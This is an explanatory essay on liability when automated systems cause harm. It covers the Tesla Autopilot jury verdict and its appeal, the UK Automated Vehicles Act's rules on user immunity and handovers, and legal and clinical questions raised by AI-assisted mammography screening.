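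### How the jury worked out the money

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's losses at $70 million, as Law360 reported.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's share | McGee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
| Dillon Angulo | $70m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
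| Total compensation | $129m | $42.57m | $86.43m |
| Punitive damages | $200m | $200m | None |

Tesla therefore owed $242.57 million. Before the trial, it had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

Tesla did not have to pay McGee's $86.43 million share because in Florida each party generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. The plaintiffs would receive nothing for that share beyond what he paid in the settlement. In a state that lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, Tesla could have owed most of the $129 million.

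Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million, but the jury had no formula for arriving at 33%. It had to compare a few seconds of recklessness with design decisions made years earlier, and another jury could reasonably have said 20% or 45%. Tesla argued that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%.

Punitive damages, unlike compensation, are meant to punish, so a court does not divide them according to the share of the loss each party caused. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than the one for compensation. The jury could impose punitive damages only on Tesla, the only defendant, so the award does not mean that jurors thought McGee's behaviour less shocking than Tesla's.

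The jury also did not explain why it awarded punitive damages. At trial, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data from the car. Tesla says that Bloom had found no bad faith and ruled the accusation irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs' lawyers use it in their closing argument as a sign of guilt. Cummings told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, some of the $200 million was for what Tesla did after the crash rather than for Autopilot's design. In October 2025, however, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for conduct in the case that Electrek quotes her as calling "willful" and "deliberate".

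### The ruling and the appeal

On 20 February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal quotes her as saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it. In a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243M Autopilot verdict*, she wrote that she had already considered and rejected nearly all of Tesla's arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), where the case was still pending in July 2026. Several organisations filed briefs supporting Tesla that month. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other industry groups, argues that a manufacturer has no duty to add features that few competitors offer and that ordinary buyers do not expect. Features spread quickly, so an omission that was normal in 2019 can look careless by the time of a trial.

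The Chamber also objects to the incentive this liability creates. The plaintiffs said that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and a driver camera, not that every car does. Tesla might therefore have escaped liability by leaving Autopilot out. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax" and warns that companies will withhold technology that saves lives. It would prefer that engineers and regulators, rather than juries, judge design choices.

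This argument is partly right. A jury hears about the driver who crashed but not about the people a safety feature saved, and hindsight makes almost any omitted feature look important. But a company may still owe more when it adds a system like Autopilot. A car without Autosteer drifts out of its lane soon after the driver stops steering, which gives the driver a reason to look up. Autosteer removes that reason, so it is fair to ask the company to supply another.

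The verdict could discourage useful technology, but how much depends on what companies would have to change. Banning Autosteer on all but a few roads might reduce safety somewhat. Suspending people who repeatedly ignore warnings would leave the feature available to everybody else. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, cites data linking driver assistance with fewer crashes and insurance claims. That category includes emergency braking, though, so the data provide little evidence on whether automatic steering saves lives by itself. As for leaving the matter to regulators, the plaintiffs never identified a rule on driver monitoring that Tesla had broken, and in practice Tesla made the decision itself.

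The argument against punitive damages is stronger. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court rejected them in another Autopilot case because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Federal courts deciding cases under Florida law normally follow such rulings. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned an earlier stage of a lawsuit, when the plaintiff was only asking to add a claim for punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that the parties in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

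Even if Tesla deserved punishment, $200 million may be too much. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Both briefs apply it only to Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows up to $127.71 million. They rely on a 2023 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensation left after a reduction for fault. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss. Under Bloom's method, the company would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

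The briefs add that the US Constitution forbids grossly excessive awards and that, where compensation is already large, punitive damages should be no higher than the compensation. The choice of rule makes a great difference to the bill:

| Possible outcome of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
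| Punitive damages equal to compensation | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial. The jury did not say which of the plaintiffs' complaints it accepted, and Tesla argues that the court must set aside the whole verdict if even one of them lacked sufficient evidence. On that view, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict because their complaint about braking was weak, even though the jury may have relied on the 23 strikeouts instead.

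### When the driver is the one who sues

Most other Autopilot suits were settled or dismissed before reaching a jury, and Electrek reports that Tesla has continued to settle cases since the Benavides verdict. The first trial over a fatal crash ended in a verdict for Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case had been drinking.

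Benavides Leon and Angulo's case was unusual because they were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were driving the car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the blame.

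If McGee had hit a tree and suffered $10 million in injuries, with the same car, the same 23 strikeouts and the same division of fault, Tesla would have owed him nothing in those states and $3.3 million in the few that only reduce a careless person's compensation. A company can therefore sell a defective monitor for years and pay little in damages, as long as the people hurt when it fails are mainly its own customers.

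## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: responsibility assigned in advance

The British Parliament has tried to settle much of the question of who is responsible before anyone dies, whereas in Arizona and Florida the argument began after a death. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may approve a car to drive itself on public roads in England, Wales and Scotland only if a named company answers for how it drives. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, after a four-year review by the official bodies that advise on law reform. Most of it is not yet in force, and ministers still have to write many of the detailed rules.

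The Act covers only vehicles that pass its "self-driving test", which means they can travel safely and legally without a person controlling them or monitoring the road "with a view to immediate intervention". Neither car in the earlier cases would pass, because Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road and George McGee had to do the same in his Tesla. A British driver in either position would still be responsible for the driving.

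A car can pass the test for some roads and conditions and fail it for others. The authorisation must list those for which it passes, so the government decides in advance where a self-driving feature is fit for use. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* faced that question six years after the crash.

### Who answers for what

The company that answers for the car's driving is the "authorised self-driving entity", which might be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must make sure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. It needs sound finances because it has to pay for software updates throughout the car's life, as well as any penalties, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A public register will show who the entity is, so people can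 find out which company to approach without first working out which supplier wrote the faulty code.

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she commits no offence through the way it drives, even if it speeds, jumps a red light or drives dangerously. She does not have to watch the road. The Department for Transport expects that she will be allowed to use the car's built-in screen, but not her phone. She must hold a licence and stay awake, sober and in the driving seat.

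Her immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a car she leaves parked illegally. She also loses it if she deliberately tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. Switching on the self-driving feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

Read literally, the immunity protects even a user who happens to look up, sees a cyclist in the car's path and does nothing. That seems wrong, but if the law punished users for failing to act on dangers they had noticed, they would either have to keep watching, the job Vasquez failed at, or be legally safer if they never looked up.

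Some vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee their journeys and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. Using such a vehicle without a licensed operator is a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if this causes a death.

### How the car hands back control

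A car with a user-in-charge may need her to drive part of the way. It then issues a "transition demand", a signal that she must take control within a set time, called the transition period. The government has to write rules for each step, so far as is reasonably practicable:

1. Anyone who could legally be sitting in the driving seat must be able to perceive the signal, including disabled users. A chime alone would not be enough for a deaf driver.
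2. The period must give her time to prepare and then take control.
3. The car must go on driving safely and legally in the meantime.
4. When the period ends, the car must alert her again.
5. If she still has not taken over, the car must deal with the situation safely.

Parliament left the length of the transition period open. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, with visible and audible warnings, after which the car must stop safely. The Department for Transport calls this an international benchmark in practice, but notes that a newer draft UN regulation lets manufacturers choose their own figure if they can justify it. The department has asked whether Britain should set a minimum, and whether the period should depend on the situation or the user.

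If the user takes the wheel after four seconds, she becomes responsible for the driving at that point. But if the car has already steered into a position where a collision is unavoidable, she is guilty of an offence only if her own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. If she does nothing, her immunity ends with the transition period, even though her hands are not on the wheel.

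### A missed handover

Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 mph on a dual carriageway while its user reads the news on the car's screen. Heavy rain starts, which the car's authorisation does not cover. The screen goes blank, a chime sounds, and the user has ten seconds to take over, during which the car travels about 730 feet. She doesn't react. When the ten seconds are up, the car sounds another alert and begins to pull over. Three seconds later it hits a cyclist at the edge of the road and breaks the cyclist's leg.

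The user's immunity ended three seconds before the collision, so she could be prosecuted for careless driving unless the offence resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. In that case the Act restores her immunity, and driving into a cyclist while pulling over appears to be such a failure. She has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If she claims instead that the ten seconds had not run out, she has to prove it.

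Small changes to the story alter the result:

| What happened | Could the user face prosecution for the driving? | Could the self-driving entity face sanctions? |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit the cyclist within the ten seconds | No | Yes, if a human driving that way would have committed an offence |
| It hit her later because it failed to stop safely | Probably not | Yes |
| It stopped as the rules require, and she was hurt avoiding it | Possibly | Only if it broke a traffic law or another requirement |
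| The user had taken the wheel and then hit her | Yes, if she drove carelessly | Only for what the car did earlier |

Even in the third case, prosecutors would have to show that the user's own conduct amounted to an offence. The Act treats her as the driver, but it does not attribute the car's actions to her unless she caused them.

The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar incidents, fine it, or require it to compensate people affected, but the entity does not face a charge of careless driving. The government can also suspend the car's authorisation, which may cover every car of that model, and one traffic offence by the car is sufficient grounds. These powers suit the problem better than prosecuting the user would, because an order to the company can change the software in all the cars, which convicting one inattentive person would not do.

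The evidence about those 13 seconds would mostly come from the car's records, which the self-driving entity would probably hold. The entity would have an interest in showing that the car had issued a proper demand and that the time had run out. The user would need the same records to defend herself. Ministers can require the entity to share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but the Act's examples do not include users.

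### Whether ten seconds is enough

Vasquez took control within three seconds when her car sounded an alert earlier in the evening. That is some evidence that a distracted person can respond to an alarm, but grabbing the wheel is easier than understanding the traffic. A person who has been reading has to work out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving, and why the alert sounded. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on how safely people resume control and whether users need special training. So when Parliament decided that responsibility would return to the user, the government had not yet settled how long the user needs to take over.

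The car must cope if the user-in-charge fails to take over, so supporters of the scheme can reply that nobody's safety should depend on that person. This improves on the arrangement in Tempe, where Uber relied on the operator to notice what the software missed. But the car has to cope only so far as is reasonably practicable, and a car that stops in a fast lane in the rain can cause a crash without malfunctioning.

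A longer period would help slower users, but at 50 mph, every extra ten seconds means the car must either drive another 730 feet in conditions it may be poorly equipped for or detect the problem ten seconds earlier. The car could slow down at once, which would give the user more time and make a collision less severe, but would create some risk from the traffic behind.

The rules also create an odd incentive to delay taking over, because a user becomes answerable for her driving once she takes control but keeps her immunity until the last second if she waits. Courts could soften this by recognising that "in the circumstances" includes having had control of the car for only a moment.

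### The insurer pays first

Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes an automated vehicle's insurer liable for accidents the vehicle causes while driving itself. An injured cyclist can therefore claim compensation without waiting for lawyers to settle who was responsible. Liability is strict, so she can claim if the car at least partly caused the accident, without having to prove that its software was defective. The insurer must pay for death, injury and most damage to other people's property.

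The cyclist's claim should still hold after the transition period ends. The 2024 Act changes the definition of "driving itself" to cover any time when an authorised self-driving feature is switched on, and the feature would presumably stay on while the car pulled over. Criminal responsibility may return to the user after ten seconds, but the insurer would still have to compensate the cyclist without proof of fault. If the user had already taken the wheel, the same insurer would cover her driving, but the cyclist would normally have to prove that the user drove carelessly.

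If the cyclist's losses come to £200,000, the insurer pays her and can then claim the money from anyone who would have been liable to her, such as the manufacturer. If she had been riding without lights and a court put 25% of the fault on her, she would receive £150,000. Calculating that reduction is awkward because the insurer has done nothing wrong to compare with her carelessness. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a study of the 2018 Act, the legal scholar James Goudkamp calls the provision a serious defect and suggests that courts might imagine a human driver who drove as the car did.

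The user can claim for her own injuries too, which an ordinary driver who causes a crash cannot do. She gets nothing if the accident happened entirely because she carelessly let the car start driving itself at the wrong time. The policy may also exclude her claim if she made software changes that it prohibits or failed to install an update that she should have known was critical to safety. If either caused the accident, the insurer must still pay the cyclist, but the policy can let it recover the money from the user.

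Victims of less advanced cars are worse off. Goudkamp imagines a pedestrian hit by a car that a human still had to monitor, after a fault that gave the driver no chance to react. The pedestrian has no claim under the 2018 Act, because the car needed monitoring, and none against the driver, who did nothing wrong. The pedestrian might be left with only a claim against the manufacturer, the kind of lawsuit that the 2018 Act spares victims of cars that need no monitoring.

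### Whether the insurer can prove a defect

The insurer can recover its money only if the cyclist would have had a claim, and if she would have needed to prove a defect in the software, so must the insurer. Goudkamp says that product liability claims in Britain are expensive and rarely succeed, that it can be hard to identify the responsible company within a corporate group, and that the company may be abroad. He also questions whether software counts as a "product" under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, as it does under the European Union's new product liability law. He suspects that insurers will mostly pursue the drivers of other vehicles, because British insurers cover them.

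If he is right, people who buy motor insurance in Britain will pay for many software failures, even when a foreign company caused them. An insurer has more money and expertise than an injured cyclist, and it may handle dozens of crashes involving the same model, so it is better placed to find a pattern. It can also charge more to insure a model that crashes often, which would put some pressure on the manufacturer. But that pressure is indirect, because the car's owner pays the premium and cannot repair the software.

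The 2018 Act has no rules on what data cars must record or whom companies must share it with. The 2024 Act lets ministers require both recording and sharing, and the Department for Transport gives settling insurance claims as an example of why companies might have to share data. But a record that a car braked late does not explain why it did. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government saw no need for a separate principle on explainability in its safety standard. Ministers could still deal with it in other rules.

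The Act also provides for government inspectors who investigate the causes of crashes without assigning blame, as the NTSB does in America. The inspectors may report facts from which readers can infer who was at fault. Ministers can decide whether courts may use the reports. If they do not allow it, an insurer will have to pay its own experts to repeat much of the work.

### False safety information

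Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death. The British Act creates new offences for companies, but they concern what a company tells the government rather than how its cars drive. A self-driving entity or licensed operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

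Suppose the company's tests had shown that its cars sometimes drifted towards cyclists when pulling over, and it left those tests out of information it had to submit. The broken leg could lead to the more serious charge if it counted as a serious injury. If the company had reported the tests honestly and the government had approved the car anyway, the company would not have committed this offence, and officials who knew of the danger would share responsibility for leaving the car on the road.

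A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is guilty too. Ministers may require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for its safety information. If the information is false, that person is guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. They can be convicted even where the company would have a defence.

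Naming somebody in advance makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody was in charge of the figures. But the nominee could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over. A compliance officer depends on what engineers tell her, while a chief executive who never asks about the tests has not necessarily connived in any wrongdoing. The danger is smaller because nobody can become the nominee without consenting, and a nominee whom the engineers deceived would have a good defence if she had made proper checks.

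### Calling a car "self-driving"

The Act also restricts advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", that companies will be able to use to market a car only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. They may still call a single feature "autonomous emergency braking", as long as they do not suggest the whole car is autonomous.

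"Autopilot" is not one of the eight terms, but a broader offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself safely and legally. Prosecutors would not need to show that the marketing caused a crash or a sale. Company officers can be guilty through neglect, whereas senior managers are liable for false safety information only if they consented to it or connived in it.

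### Remote staff who advise but do not drive

A driverless shuttle stops behind a parked van. A worker in a control room looks through its cameras and confirms that it may pull out. The shuttle steers itself around the van and knocks down a cyclist.

The companies' positions are fairly clear. The self-driving entity can face sanctions for how the shuttle drove unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the only cause. If both companies contributed, the government can pursue both. As under the user-in-charge rules, the shuttle's insurer should pay the cyclist.

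The worker's position is less clear. She has no immunity, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. She may not need it, since the Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, and approving a manoeuvre that the software then carries out does not obviously count. Steering the shuttle with a joystick would count, but drawing a path on a screen for the shuttle to follow is harder to classify. If she watches continuously, ready to stop the shuttle, it is no longer travelling "autonomously" as the Act defines it.

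Even if a remote operator is not the driver, prosecutors could in principle consider offences that do not require a person to be driving. She might have seen only part of the road, through a camera, while looking after several other vehicles. The organisation licensed to run the vehicles would have decided how many she handled and what she could see. The licensing rules could protect her by limiting that number and requiring the organisation to record what was on her screen. Shoosmiths' *Steering the future* lists the responsibilities and training of remote operators among the matters on which the government has sought views.

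### What is in force

The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Until then, much of the scheme will not be in operation.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The insurer pays first | In force since 21 April 2021, but only for vehicles on an official list |
| Offences of tampering with a car's software or installing unsuitable software | In force |
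| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May 2026, except for the penalties |
| Protected marketing terms | Due to start on 7 January 2027 |
| Safety principles | Consultation closed on 9 September 2026; both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version |
| Authorisation, user immunity, transition demands, operator licences and data sharing | Awaiting implementation and detailed regulations |

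Much of the rest of the Act depends on the safety principles, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until they take effect. Simon Lightwood announced the draft to Parliament on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). By law, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver meets. According to Simmons & Simmons, the government had not responded by late July to the evidence it gathered on transition demands and operator licensing.

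Companies can meanwhile apply to run pilot taxi and bus services. If a pilot vehicle has a safety driver who must watch the road and be ready to intervene, that driver is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was.

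## Breast screening and radiology: when doctor and software disagree

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will free a car's user from watching the road. In medicine, a doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis, even when software examines the scan first and determines how many doctors look at it.

Researchers have tested this arrangement most thoroughly in breast screening, which looks for cancer in women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). More than 99% of the women have no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. Many countries are short of radiologists to read them.

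### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of reading in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed the images first. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened next:

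1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's conclusion.
3. The radiologists knew the score before they began. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas, which they looked at after reading the images without the marks.
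4. They either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Their instructions were to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers had to decide in advance how much safety they would give up to reduce the workload. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), they would consider the trial a success if the AI group had at most 20% more interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings.

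*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or 12% fewer. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial still met its own test, but narrowly, because an 18% increase was just within the limit it had set.

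Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. In the first 80,000 women, screening detected 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and 22 of the 41 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. In the full trial, however, the higher detection rate held for invasive cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that none of the MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

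### Where the time came from

Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in a control group of almost the same size. That is 1.16 readings per woman instead of 2.08. If two radiologists read a tenth of the examinations and one reads the rest, the average should be about 1.1, so nearly all of the saving came from removing the second radiologist from nine examinations in ten. The researchers counted readings rather than minutes, so the figure does not show whether anybody worked faster.

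Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which would be about 23 cancers among the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group. To make up for losing the second reader in most cases, the trial kept one for the riskiest tenth, where earlier studies of the same software had located 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detects, and gave the remaining reader the software's scores and marks. Because the trial made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Giving the software to two radiologists for every woman might have caught still more cancers, but it would not have reduced the radiologists' work.

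Some cancers get low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied MASAI's version of Transpara to 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The 80,136 that scored 1 to 7 included 93 cancers, about one in 860. Radiologists had caught 32 of them at screening, and the other 61 appeared later. Only those 32 could have been missed for lack of a second reader, and one radiologist alone would have caught many of them. With a newer version of the software, 77 cancers got low scores, and radiologists had caught ten of them. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

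Suppose the software gives a woman's mammogram a score of 3. One radiologist, who can see the score, clears it. A year later the woman finds a lump, and doctors looking back at the old image can make out a faint shadow. Every radiologist sometimes makes this kind of mistake, but the screening service had removed the colleague whose job was to catch it. The radiologist is the obvious person to blame because nobody else looked at the image at the time.

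The service also has a good defence. It can cite a large randomised trial in which this way of working caught more cancers overall. The trial is a strong reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't help the woman, who may have lost the one check that would have worked for her. She would also struggle to prove that a second reader would have seen the shadow.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A more radical proposal is to let the software clear low-risk mammograms by itself. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 114,229 past mammograms from one American hospital system, 864 of them from women with cancer. The program Mirai scored each mammogram, and the researchers compared two cut-off scores below which no radiologist would read the mammogram.

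| | Cut-off of 0.05 | Cut-off of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that no radiologist reads | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among those images | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Extra missed cancers, if radiologists do better on the rest | 0 | 121 |

The last row assumes that radiologists, with fewer images to read, would notice 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed. Bernstein and colleagues stress that nobody knows the true figure.

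They call the higher cut-off "mathematically optimal" because it gives the highest sum of two percentages: the share of cancers that the software keeps for a radiologist and the share of healthy women that it clears. This formula contains a value judgement, because it gives the two percentages equal weight even though there were 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer. In effect, using it means accepting one more cancer that no radiologist sees in exchange for 131 fewer normal images to read. A hospital may think that reasonable, but somebody there should have to defend it, just as the university in the earlier example has to defend the threshold of its mail filter.

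### How jurors judge a radiologist who missed something

When a radiologist does read the image, lawyers can use the software's finding against her. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University who also led the simulation, and his colleagues tested this effect in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the rest read about one who missed a cancer in the chest of a patient who later died.

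The researchers randomly varied what each person learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
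| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the images it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for overruling software that turned out to be right. When the radiologist and the software missed the same thing, the jurors judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly than one working without AI, and that difference could have been due to chance.

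Learning the software's error rates changed many people's minds about the brain bleed case. If half of the software's flags are false alarms, a radiologist has a good reason not to trust every flag. If software that seldom misses anything missed the bleed, it was probably hard to see. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people often think of AI as magic, and that learning it makes mistakes gives them more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it. But error rates helped much less in the cancer case, so a radiologist cannot rely on them in her defense.

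The jurors may have been fair, since a flag gives a doctor more reason to look again. But a trial covers only the flag that proved correct, so jurors don't hear about the flagged women whom the radiologist rightly cleared. According to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, ScreenPoint expects 167 cancers in every 1,000 mammograms that Transpara puts in its highest risk category, which means about five in six women in that category do not have cancer.

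*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it. Berlin was writing about hindsight, before modern AI. Software can now point out the abnormality before the harm happens, and *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store its findings with the images.

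Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, without hearing rival experts or deliberating with eleven other people, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real trials. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because each juror read a randomly assigned version. These comparisons also matter outside the courtroom, since most malpractice claims settle and lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind.

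### Why it is safer to agree

A radiologist who thinks a flag is wrong still takes less legal risk by recalling the patient than by clearing them. A patient who is recalled for nothing has an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, but is unlikely to sue. If the radiologist clears the patient and the software was right, she may face a jury like those in Bernstein's study. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients and everyone who pays for health care bear the cost of the extra tests.

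MASAI shows little sign of such over-referral. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. But Swedish radiologists have less to fear from juries, because patients there usually claim from an insurance scheme that does not require them to prove that a particular doctor was careless. The same software might lead to more recalls in an American hospital.

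Radiologists can reduce their legal risk when they disagree with software by first reading the scan without its result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, again with software that had correctly flagged the scan. Jurors sided against the radiologist in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist had looked once, with the software's result already on screen, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read the scan alone and then again with the result.

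In both versions of the case, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The jurors may have credited the radiologist for the extra effort or for forming an independent opinion, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It also measured only blame, not whether reading twice catches more bleeds. Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. A hospital that bought the software to save time may not want to use that time to protect its doctors from lawsuits.

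People other than American jurors also think this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. German courts rely on medical experts they appoint, so the team surveyed German doctors as well as ordinary people in both countries. In their scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy at either the standard dose or an unusual one.

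All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice than to accept it when the advice was the standard dose. This is unsurprising, because rejecting it also meant departing from normal practice. When the doctor gave the unusual dose, Americans rated the decision 5.16 on a scale from 1 to 7 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German doctors made a similar distinction, though ordinary Germans hardly did. The AI's support therefore made the same treatment seem slightly more reasonable to Americans and German doctors, but choosing a dose is a different task from spotting a shadow on an X-ray.

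### When the software misleads the radiologist

Agreeing with the software protects patients only when the software is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations even against other evidence. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and these made even very experienced radiologists less accurate.

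Later studies found similar effects. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, and that wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works. Bernstein says his group has found that an AI error can cause radiologists to misjudge a case they had judged correctly without AI. Doctors may also get out of practice. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterward. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

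These findings are compatible with MASAI. Experimenters give their subjects many wrong suggestions, but in screening the software is wrong about relatively few women, so radiologists can occasionally be misled and still catch more cancers in total. The harm would fall on the few women whose cancers get a low score. A low score means that only one radiologist reads the scan, and it may also make that radiologist less suspicious, so protection is weakest when the software has made a mistake. A screening service could reduce the score's influence on the radiologist by hiding it until they had recorded an opinion, whereas MASAI hid only the marks.

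### Who pays for the missed cancer

If the woman whose mammogram scored 3 sued for malpractice, the court would compare the radiologist with a competent peer. If most competent radiologists would also have overlooked the cancer, the claim would fail.

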